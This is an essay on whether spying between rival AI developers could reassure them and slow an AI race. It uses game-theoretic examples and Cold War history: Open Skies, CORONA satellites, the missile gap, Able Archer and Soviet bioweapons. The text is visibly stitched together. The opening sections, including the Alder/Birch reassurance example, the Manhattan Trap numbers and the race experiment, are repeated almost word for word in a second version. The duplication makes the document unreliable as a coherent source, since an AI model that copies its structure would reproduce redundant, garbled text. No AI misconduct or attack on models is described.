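# Spying on Rival AI Projects as a Way to Steady an AI Race

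## What would it mean for spying to make an AI race safer?

An AI race is a contest between developers or states in which coming first is worth so much that the contestants have reason to give up safety for speed. Most people who write about such races consider spying a danger, because a spy can pass the leader's work to a less careful rival. A less common argument, drawn from nuclear arms control, is that rivals who can see what the other side is doing have less reason to race out of fear. The United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other's missile sites to check compliance with their treaties.

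Companies, like governments, are racing to develop AI. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom" for commercial gain can make the risks of AI more acute.

### Why being first tempts developers to skip safety work

A project's lead is how far it is ahead of the next most advanced project, in time or in capability. In most industries a lead of a few months matters little. AI may differ because it could undergo an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that begins when AI systems improve AI research themselves. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that rivals only a few months behind could then be many technological generations behind, and that the leading state might be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely.

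Safety work, meanwhile, takes time. Developers have to test a system, study how it works, and be willing to hold it back "when something looks wrong" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In an example from Shulman and Armstrong, a developer gives its AI enough computing power to run at superhuman speed or in a great many copies. Research goes faster, but the human staff can no longer supervise it in any detail. An accident would threaten everyone, while the rewards would go mostly to the winner, so each contestant has reason to take a larger risk than all of them together would choose. The contestants least worried about the danger are also the most likely to take the lead.

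A developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend a year on safety and still finish first, which a developer only two weeks ahead could not do. The usual view is therefore that spying and leaks cause lead erosion, in which rivals steal, copy or learn from the leader's work and the time available for caution shrinks. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 came only four years after the first American one and "benefited from extensive espionage", as Shulman and Armstrong noted. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers the American lead over China already far shorter than the many years of slowdown that would make the risk very small. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda, Dafoe (2018) reasoned that if close races are more dangerous, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. Dafoe did not settle whether close races are more dangerous,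 and cited an economic model in which contestants race hardest when they are far apart.

### Reassurance, verification and warning

Spying could make an AI race safer through reassurance, which is when a project learns that its rival is far behind and slows down. Suppose a project called Alder needs six months for safety tests, but its managers guess that a rival, Birch, is three months behind, so they plan to stop testing after two months. Then their analysts learn that Birch's best system still fails at tasks that Alder's system mastered a year and a half ago, so Alder runs the full six months of tests. Birch hasn't promised anything and may not know it is being watched.

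An example in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) shows how much such news might matter. Suppose American leaders are about to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, and they think there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. Leaders who care above all about national survival will go ahead. Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain why a state might gamble with human extinction, but it also shows how intelligence could change the decision. A reliable report that cut the 20% to 5% would make waiting the safer choice. A report that raised it to 40% would strengthen the case for building, and nobody knows beforehand which report the spies will bring back.

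One experiment gives a little support to the idea that leaders ease off. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play a simplified race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players in front tended to choose it less. I would not rely heavily on this result.

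## What would it mean for spying to make an AI race safer?

An AI race is a contest between developers or states in which coming first is worth so much that they have reason to give up safety for speed. Most people who write about such races consider spying a danger, because a spy can pass the leader's work to a less careful rival. A less common argument is that spying can make a race safer, because rivals who can see what the other side is doing have less reason to race out of fear. This argument comes from nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union photographed each other's missile sites to check that the other side was complying with treaties.

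Both companies and governments are racing to develop AI. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom" for commercial gain can make the risks of AI more acute.

### Why being first tempts developers to skip safety work

A project's lead is how far it is ahead of the next most advanced project, in time or in capability. A lead of a few months matters little in most industries, but it may matter more in AI because of an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that begins when AI systems improve AI research themselves. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that rivals only a few months behind could then be many technological generations behind, and that the leading state might be able to safely disarm even a nuclear power.

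Safety work takes time. Developers have to test a system, study how it works, and be willing to hold a model back "when something looks wrong" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In an example from Shulman and Armstrong, a developer can give its AI enough computing power to run at superhuman speed or in a great many copies. Research goes faster, but the human staff can no longer supervise it in any detail. An accident would threaten everyone, while the rewards of winning would go mostly to the winner, so each contestant has reason to run a larger risk than all of them together would choose. The contestants least worried about the danger are also the most likely to take the lead.

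A developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend a year on safety and still finish first, but a two-week lead leaves little time for caution. The usual view is that spying and leaks cause lead erosion, in which rivals steal, copy or learn from the leader's work and so reduce the time available for caution. The Soviet bomb test of 1949, only four years after the first American one, "benefited from extensive espionage", as Shulman and Armstrong noted. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the American lead over China is already far shorter than the many years of slowdown that would make the risk very small. Dafoe (2018), in the research agenda *AI Governance*, reasoned that if close races are more dangerous, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. But Dafoe did not settle whether close races are more dangerous, and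 cited an economic model in which contestants race hardest when they are far apart.

### Reassurance, verification and warning

Imagine two projects, Alder and Birch. Alder's safety tests need six months, but its managers guess that Birch is only three months behind, so they plan to stop testing after two. Then their analysts learn that Birch's best system still fails at tasks that Alder's system mastered a year and a half ago, so Alder runs the full six months of tests. This is reassurance, in which a project slows down because it learns that its rival is far behind. Birch has promised nothing and may not know that Alder is spying on it.

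*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a numerical example to explain why a state might risk human extinction by building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Suppose American leaders are about to build it and think there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back, which they consider an equal disaster. Leaders who care above all about national survival will go ahead. Intelligence about China could change that decision. If a reliable report lowered the 20% to 5%, waiting would become the safer choice. If the report raised it to 40%, the case for building would be stronger, and leaders can't know beforehand which report they will get.

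A little experimental evidence supports the idea that leaders ease off. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played a simplified race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players in front tended to choose it less. The evidence is thin because it comes from an exploratory analysis that followed two failed predictions, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Players also knew and responded to their rival's previous move throughout, so the experiment doesn't compare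 them with players who lacked that information.

Verification means checking that a party keeps to an agreement. Say Alder and Birch both promise to start no training run above a certain size for a year, and each would keep the promise if it were sure the other would too. Each studies satellite pictures of the other's data centres and sees no new construction, so both keep the promise. Arms controllers use the term "national technical means" for a state's own remote monitoring equipment, such as these satellites, which lets it check a treaty without sending inspectors.

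The two projects are in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing but will race if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with a small game. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these results if the column player's payoff comes first.) If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11%.

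So even fairly poor monitoring can be enough, since it only has to raise each side's confidence above that threshold. The threshold depends on invented numbers, though. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each side would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would show restraint.

Warning addresses a different fear, that of being surprised. Birch is now a secret government project, and Alder's leaders hear only rumours about it. They cannot rule out that Birch will unveil something overwhelming next month, so they launch a crash programme and suspend their safety reviews. If they had trusted their intelligence service to spot such a thing six months ahead, they could have waited for a sign of it, even without evidence that Birch was far behind or had kept a promise.

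Advance warning of a rival's progress calms only the people who receive it and believe it. Dafoe cites Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence officers knew well how far the Soviet programme had come, and the Eisenhower administration, which didn't want a space race, tried to persuade the public that the satellite was not very important. Within months, the United States still reoriented its technology policy and founded ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA.

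### Capability information and technique information

Alder's managers needed to know how good Birch's system was, but not how to build it. Capability information is knowledge of what a rival's AI can do and how fast it is progressing. Technique information is knowledge of how a rival's AI is built, including code, methods and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). The fear of lead erosion is chiefly about technique information, because a thief who copies the weights has the model. The case for watching rivals depends only on capability information and enough knowledge of their conduct to check any promises.

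In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. A competitor can see from the record how fast OpenAI has improved, but would still have to work out for itself how to do the same.

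Learning what a rival can do sometimes also helps a team learn how to do it. Engineers who learn that a rival has solved a problem know that a solution exists, which may save them months of doubt. Information about capabilities may also do harm even when it teaches nothing technical, since in some formal models of AI races teams take more risks when they can see each other's progress.

### Who controls what a rival learns

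Intelligence gathering, or spying in the broad sense, means learning about a rival without its consent. It includes human agents, hacking, interception, satellites and the study of public sources such as job advertisements. Information can also reach a rival in other ways, which differ in who decides what is revealed.

| Channel | Who chooses what comes out | Grounds for belief | Grounds for doubt |
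|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | The watcher, within its reach | The target did not offer the information | The target may have planted it |
| Open monitoring | Both sides, by agreement | Inspectors see for themselves | The agreement may leave sites out |
| Leaks by staff | One employee | The leaker often takes a personal risk | One person sees only part of a project, and may hold a grudge |
| Voluntary disclosure | The project itself | Exposure of a lie would be costly | The project picks the figures |

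Open monitoring faces a transparency-security trade-off, because access that proves compliance also reveals secrets that a rival can exploit. Katzke and Futerman take this idea from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who consider it the main reason arms control agreements are so rare. Leaks have a similar drawback, without any agreement to share information. Katzke and Futerman count whistleblowing among the useful checks on a treaty, but an employee who leaks documents may reveal methods along with evidence of cheating.

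A project that discloses voluntarily can keep its techniques to itself, but its rivals may then wonder what else it has withheld. Twelve days after OpenAI's publication, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with the company's own figures on the same measure, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. Outsiders were already suspicious of calls for a slowdown. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei, who wants the race to go slower, runs the company that is winning it. A competitor could reasonably suspect a leader in that position of wanting to protect its lead, even if the concern is sincere.

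### What the argument needs

Spying can make an AI race safer only if the information it provides is accurate, timely and believed, and can be gathered without also acquiring the rival's technology. The project doing the spying must also prefer restraint once it is reassured.

It is hard to judge a rival's progress accurately, even with the rival's own figures. Kaplan objected that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 are almost level on perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability. GPT-4.5 does better than o3 on perplexity but scores lower on the index, by 137 to 149, so a lab that watched only perplexity would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 ahead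 of o3.

The faster a state can win by cheating, the sooner its rivals need a report of it. A state that breaks a nuclear treaty can be punished afterwards. Shulman and Armstrong feared that a state which secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions, so even an accurate report would come too late. Dafoe therefore expects cooperation to be more likely where compliance is "easily, publicly, and rapidly verifiable" and where the breakout time, the interval between breaking an agreement and gaining a dangerous advantage from it, is long.

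Rivals may dismiss a true report, or believe a false one and relax when they should not. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that its model's perplexity looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Kaplan worried that companies would do this to evade a shared limit, but a project could also do it to seem further behind than it is.

Whether spies can learn what a rival's AI can do without also learning how to build it depends on how they spy. A satellite picture of a building site contains no code, but a hacker who breaks into a laboratory's network to read its test scores may also be able to reach the model weights. If the laboratory discovers the intrusion, it cannot know that the hacker wanted only the scores.

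Whether spying makes a race safer also depends on the watcher's own preferences, which better spying can't supply. Managers who learn that they are far ahead may spend the spare months on safety, or on getting further ahead. Much depends on what people who model races call enmity, which is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. The greater the enmity, the more danger a team will accept to avoid coming second, even to a careful rival. The payoff from racing alone also matters. In Katzke and Futerman's game, a team that raced alone got 2, while each team got 10 if both held back. If the 2 were a 12, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do. News that a rival was holding back would then encourage a team to race. Spying could still help, but only by deterring cheating. A team tempted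 to cheat would have to expect its rival to find out early enough to start racing too, which would cut the cheat's payoff from 12 to 1.

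## Did watching the enemy calm the nuclear arms race?

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) used a story about a burglar to explain how fear alone can start a fight. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who has one too. Both would be glad if the burglar left. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect the burglar of thinking so, and either may fire in self-defence. Schelling saw the same danger between the United States and the Soviet Union. A nuclear war could begin without either government wanting one, as long as each thought it better to strike first than to wait to be attacked.

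Better information ought to help people in this position. The Cold War offers a few chances to check whether it did.

### How much reassurance is enough

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, an early version of the book's analysis, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into war, with each one's fear magnifying the other's. He answered with a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Each side also has some chance, *P*, of attacking without good reason, for example through madness or by mistake.

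A side that holds back gets 1 with probability 1 − *P* and −0.5 with probability *P*. A side that attacks gets 0.5 with probability 1 − *P* and otherwise nothing. Holding back is better when *P* is below 0.5. More generally, if a successful surprise attack gains the attacker *h* and the victim loses the same amount, holding back is better when *P* is below 1 − *h*.

In this game, the two sides' fears do not build up gradually. If both sides' *P* is below the threshold, both hold back. If even one side's *P* is well above it, the other has reason to attack first, and the unreliable side, knowing this, attacks too. A photograph that lowers a general's estimate of *P* from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore prevents a war, but lowering it further to 0.1 changes no decision.

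Warning systems work differently, by making a surprise attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 1.5, more than peace. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides attack. But if warning systems cut the chance of surprise to 40%, an attack is worth only 0.6 on average, and both sides can hold back again if *P* is under 0.4. A government may therefore gain by paying for its enemy's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy the padlock for that partner.

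Schelling (2005) came closer to recommending spies in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay. Schelling wrote that ancient despots knew how to keep the peace with rivals they hated. They drank wine from the same glass, held hostages from each other's families, and even "deliberately exchanged spies to facilitate transmittal of authentic information". This was an aside, and Schelling did not propose that Washington and Moscow trade agents. He mainly proposed that enemies look for ways to cooperate on military matters without trusting each other.

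A year later this had become the working definition of arms control. In *Strategy and arms control*, Schelling and Halperin (1961) used the term for any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or cheaper to prepare for. Their definition doesn't require either side to give up weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, likewise described arms control as collaboration with a potential enemy that might not always reduce the level of armament.

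Schelling thought that more watching could sometimes do harm. Hurricane winds once grounded a very large share of the B-36 bombers, then the main American nuclear threat. It does little harm if an enemy knows that such things can happen, but inspectors at the airfields would have told the enemy that it could attack safely for the next few days. Schelling similarly warned that a satellite that looks like a friendly source of warning one year may look like a targeting aid the next.

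A system that is good at detecting preparations for an attack also won't necessarily help an innocent government clear itself. A government planning an attack will hide the evidence, so its rival needs a system that can find it. In a false alarm, though, both governments want the truth to come out, and the accused one needs a way to prove quickly that its bombers are still on the ground. Schelling treated these as separate requirements, and the war scare of 1983 shows why the difference matters.

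### From Open Skies to the treaties of 1972

President Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other take photographs from the air. The proposal, which became known as Open Skies, did not require either side to give up any weapons. Schelling admired it for recognising that a country which plans no attack has an interest in letting its enemy see this "through his own eyes".

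The Soviet leaders turned the proposal down over drinks the same evening, a reaction that Bohlen (1955) recorded as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower that the flights would only help each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments it already had, and that the right way to lower tension was to reduce armaments. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but only about wartime, and Eisenhower answered that in peacetime such photographs would reassure both countries that neither was about to attack. Time later reported that *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had called the idea "spying".

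Khrushchev had a practical reason to refuse the exchange. Much about American forces was already public, while Soviet secrecy hid how few bombers and missiles could reach the United States. The Soviets would therefore have learned less than the Americans, and the exchange would have reassured the Americans by exposing Soviet weakness.

The United States took its photographs anyway, from U-2 aircraft that began flying over Soviet territory in 1956. A Soviet missile brought one down on 1 May 1960. In *Summit Conference Statement*, Khrushchev (1960) called the flight a "provocative act" and an espionage mission. *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*, a contemporary account, describes how the Paris summit broke up over the incident.

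Three months later an American CORONA satellite returned the first useful photographs from orbit. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a CORONA satellite stayed up for about a day before dropping its film to Earth, and analysts in Washington might wait several more days to see it. The pictures were coarse, but each mission covered a huge area. Soviet diplomats objected to spying from space until 1963, the year after the Soviet Union began flying its own photographic satellites. Schelling had wondered in 1960 whether the two countries would develop a tradition of leaving each other's satellites alone, and in practice they did.

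In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave legal protection to their practice of watching each other. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972; University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy), known as the ABM Treaty, has each side check compliance with its own national technical means. Neither may interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" to obstruct them, although both could continue their existing construction practices. The treaty also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise ambiguous activities and unintended interference before anyone made a public accusation. Article V of the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles (reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021) protects national technical means in the same terms.

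Some lawyers had already defended spying on similar grounds. In 1962 the Australian jurist Julius Stone suggested that nuclear rivals share an interest in tolerating each other's espionage, because mutual knowledge makes a surprise attack harder. In 2003 Christopher Baker, an American legal writer, argued that states tolerate spying because it lets them check whether their partners keep their promises, which makes them more willing to sign agreements.

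The 1972 treaties support this for satellites. The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credited the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means. Self-interest evidently played a part, since an American report on the negotiations, quoted in The Space Review, noted the Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". But the treaty protects only methods consistent with international law, and it never mentions human agents or flights through another country's airspace. The two governments had agreed to tolerate only monitoring that both could do from a distance, and they went on imprisoning spies.

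### What the satellites could check

Satellites were attractive mainly because a country could use them without anyone's permission. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions because of a dispute over inspections. According to a State Department summary in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways to verify the 1972 agreements without access to the other side's territory.

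By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to write that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they reasoned that CORONA would have photographed any that existed. American officials had also feared in the mid-1960s that the Soviet Union would deploy a large missile defence system, which might have weakened an American retaliatory strike. By the end of the decade, better intelligence from satellites and other sources showed that it was not about to do so. The Space Review concludes that this made it possible to negotiate the ABM Treaty with confidence.

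Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, claimed in 1972 that confidence in the intelligence estimates had allowed President Nixon to enter the talks and sign. Helms was speaking at the opening of a classified museum display about CORONA, so his audience was friendly. A budget fight three years earlier provides better evidence. The Nixon administration had cancelled HEXAGON, the successor to CORONA, to save money. CIA officials got it reinstated partly by showing that the American negotiating proposals assumed the coverage HEXAGON would provide.

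Satellites could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and neither could observation from the ground. This was a serious gap because one missile could carry several warheads that separated in space and flew to different targets. American negotiators considered a ban on testing such missiles. In 1969, Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, explained why a ban would be hard to define. American photographic satellites also released several objects, the capsules that brought back their film. Allen considered the time and place of release, weight, drag and propulsion, and found nothing that would reliably distinguish a film capsule from a warhead.

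The 1972 agreements limited launchers but not the number of warheads each could carry, and the American stock of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. The agreements left warheads out partly because neither country could count the other's, and partly because the United States was ahead in multiple-warhead technology and did not much want to give it up. Still, the two countries kept adding warheads and stopped adding only launchers, which they could count.

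Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that most observers think the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, mostly kept their bilateral treaties. The strongest monitoring systems, which combined satellites with inspections, have no known major failures and caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted, though undiscovered violations would not appear in the record. Sceptics doubted the earlier agreements in particular. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* cited allegations that the Soviet Union had stretched the 1972 terms to their legal limit, if not broken them, and was developing ways to hinder American monitoring.

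Treaties also include promises about what each side will be able to see next year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*, written before then, predicted that losing the treaty's limits and exchanges of information would push both militaries to plan for the worst case. Satellites are better than ever, and the organisation thinks large-scale construction of missile silos is now nearly impossible to hide.

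### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American officials expected the Soviet Union to pull far ahead in intercontinental missiles. A 1958 intelligence estimate put the possible Soviet force as high as 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of this "missile gap". As late as June 1961, the CIA estimated that the Soviets already had 50 to 100 launchers in place.

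As CORONA photographs accumulated, a new estimate in September 1961 cut the number to between 10 and 25, with little increase expected in the coming months. Historians usually put the true figure at about four. If the argument for spying is right, this is when spying should have done the most to calm the arms race, because the information was accurate, came from a source officials trusted, and showed that the United States was far ahead.

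The United States nevertheless built a force of 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine missiles, completed in 1967. In March of that year, President Lyndon Johnson said in Nashville that space photography had shown the earlier guesses to be badly wrong. "We were building things we didn't need to build," he said. Most of the build-up took place after the satellites had disproved the missile gap, although people who favour reconnaissance often quote Johnson's remark as proof that satellites saved money.

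One explanation is that missiles take years to build, and a photograph shows only what is already there. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued in September 1967 that the United States had a larger nuclear force than it needed because in 1961 it had to guard against what the Soviet Union might build later. McNamara thought a smaller force would have been enough if the United States had known more about Soviet plans. Photographs could not have supplied that information, although a well-placed spy might have.

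Domestic politics is another possible explanation. According to the journalist David Halberstam, White House staff suggested to Kennedy that 450 land-based missiles would do the same job as the 950 McNamara was requesting. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". If the story is true, the decision-makers believed the intelligence, but it did not determine how many missiles they requested. Photographs may still have prevented a larger build-up, since the Air Force had wanted several thousand missiles. Nobody can say how many the United States would have built without the photographs.

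The discovery also affected the Soviet side, since watching a weaker rival can frighten the rival while calming the watcher. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said in a speech that American forces could do as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The speech reassured American allies, but it also showed Khrushchev that the United States had seen through the bluff. A year later Soviet missiles were in Cuba. Historians disagree about Khrushchev's motives, but many think he was partly trying to make up quickly for Soviet nuclear inferiority.

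The missile gap was typical, according to an article in The New York Review of Books written while the two governments were completing the SALT II treaty. It reviewed twenty years of American predictions and found that they had consistently exaggerated the Soviet threat and fed a spiral of building. On that view, accurate information should usually slow a race. Laurence Martin, a British strategist, noted that this belief was widespread among writers on arms control, but pointed out that governments can also err through complacency. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank sympathetic to nuclear modernisation, went further and disputed that rivals would show restraint if the United States did.

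The record of the 1960s fits poorly with the *New York Review* article. After overestimating the Soviet missile force at the start of the decade, American intelligence repeatedly underestimated how fast it would grow. The Soviet Union passed the American total of land-based missiles around 1970 and had about 1,600 built or under construction by 1972, while the United States stayed at 1,054. Satellites revealed bad news about as reliably as good news, so they could not guarantee reassurance.

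### The German bomb

Refugee physicists warned the American and British governments that Germany might build an atomic bomb first. The worry was reasonable in 1939, since German scientists had discovered nuclear fission. By 1942 German officials had decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. The Americans did not know that, and in the same year, still fearing a German bomb, they began the Manhattan Project, an enormous effort that cost about two billion dollars.

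Correct information about Germany's bomb program arrived in November 1944, when a scientific intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg and found the papers of a leading German physicist. The papers showed that Germany was years behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later recalled telling an American officer that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, since the United States would not have to use its own. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

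Work at Los Alamos continued without pause, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined to deter a German bomb, is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds once that reason was gone. Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, saying at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, but no other witness confirms the remark.

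By the end of 1944 the Allied bomb project no longer depended on its original motive, the fear of a German bomb. Thousands of people had spent years on the project, the factories were running, and the war against Japan was still going on. A good spy in Berlin could have corrected the mistaken belief about Germany, but that would have mattered more in 1942. Even then the Allies might have gone ahead, because a weapon that could end the war was attractive whether or not Germany was working on one.

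### Sputnik

When the American public reacted to Sputnik in October 1957, it lacked the reassuring intelligence that well-informed officials had. Eisenhower knew from U-2 photographs that Soviet forces were weaker than newspapers supposed, but he could not publish the evidence without admitting to the flights. Some officials saw an advantage in Sputnik. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally helped the United States by establishing that satellites may pass freely over other countries, which American spy satellites would soon need to do.

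None of this calmed the public. Within a year, Congress and the president had responded to public pressure by creating NASA (the civilian space agency), ARPA, and a large programme of federal support for scientific education. Eisenhower yielded less to that pressure on weapons. That autumn the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, urged him to spend about $44 billion over five years on missiles and fallout shelters, and he rejected most of the proposal.

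Schelling, writing three years afterwards, thought the American response had been too calm. The essay refers to its "complacency" and suggests that Americans felt safe because both sides already had so many weapons that a Soviet lead in rockets did not seem decisive. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of national panic. Perhaps both are partly right, and newspapers and politicians were alarmed while the people who decided on nuclear forces had private reasons not to be. A president with secret evidence could hold down the arms budget for a while, but he could not use that evidence to win the argument, and the next presidential election depended partly on belief in a missile gap that did not exist.

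### The war scare of 1983

In 1981 the Soviet leadership ordered its intelligence services to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a nuclear first strike. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The services told their officers in Western capitals to report things like lights on late in defence ministries and unusual activity at blood banks.

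Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that officers sent Moscow the alarming signs it wanted, often without believing them, and that analysts there read the reports as evidence. RYaN was, in Schelling's terms, a system for finding guilt, and it had no equally strong procedure for recording innocence. For example, a dark office window at midnight did not prove that nobody was planning a war. Watching a rival more closely in this way can increase the watcher's fear.

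A human spy may have helped calm the arms race. In November 1983, NATO staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters in Brussels, reportedly told his superiors that he saw no preparations for a real attack. Rupp would probably have noticed if NATO was about to go to war. But the story comes mainly from him and former East German intelligence officers, and no known Soviet document shows that his report changed a decision in Moscow.

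Historians also disagree about how much danger there was to avert. A presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Soviet leaders never seriously expected an attack during the exercise. If Miles is right, Rupp's message confirmed what Soviet leaders already thought.

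Spying seems to have had a clearer effect in the other direction. Gordievsky told the British, and through them the Americans, that the Soviet fear was at least partly sincere. This gave the West a reason to behave less alarmingly, though it reassured nobody about Soviet weapons. In November 1983 President Reagan wrote in his diary that somebody ought to tell the Soviets nobody intended to attack them, and in January 1984 he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech. He also had other reasons to soften his tone, including an election.

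The arms race did not slow down. The United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe in the same month as Able Archer, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks about them. Any reassurance may have made war less likely without leading either side to build fewer weapons.

### Biological weapons and false secrets

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972, the year of the ABM Treaty, the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work was done by Biopreparat, an organisation that looked from outside like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme.

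The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and satellites were a poor substitute. They could spot a missile silo, which has a distinctive shape and takes months to dig, but a fermenter that grows anthrax can stand in an ordinary building and looks much like one that makes vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth and said so publicly the next year, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible for years.

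The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade. The reassuring record Baker describes covers only nuclear treaties, where inspectors and satellites had large or radioactive objects to look for.

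The Soviet side had the opposite problem. The United States really had given up its offensive biological weapons programme, but many Soviet officials assumed the announcement was a trick. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found derelict or converted buildings. Seeing the sites persuaded him, as Schelling would have expected, but the visit came about twenty years too late to influence the Soviet decision to expand.

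American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. During the Cold War the FBI and the US Army ran double agents, whom Soviet intelligence regarded as its own spies but who passed on material that Americans had prepared. One of them, an army sergeant named Joseph Cassidy, gave Soviet officers thousands of pages of mostly genuine documents over some twenty years. According to the journalist David Wise, in the 1960s these included false information about an American breakthrough in nerve gas, meant to make Soviet chemists waste time on a dead end. Wise raised the possibility that it had spurred them to develop better nerve agents instead.

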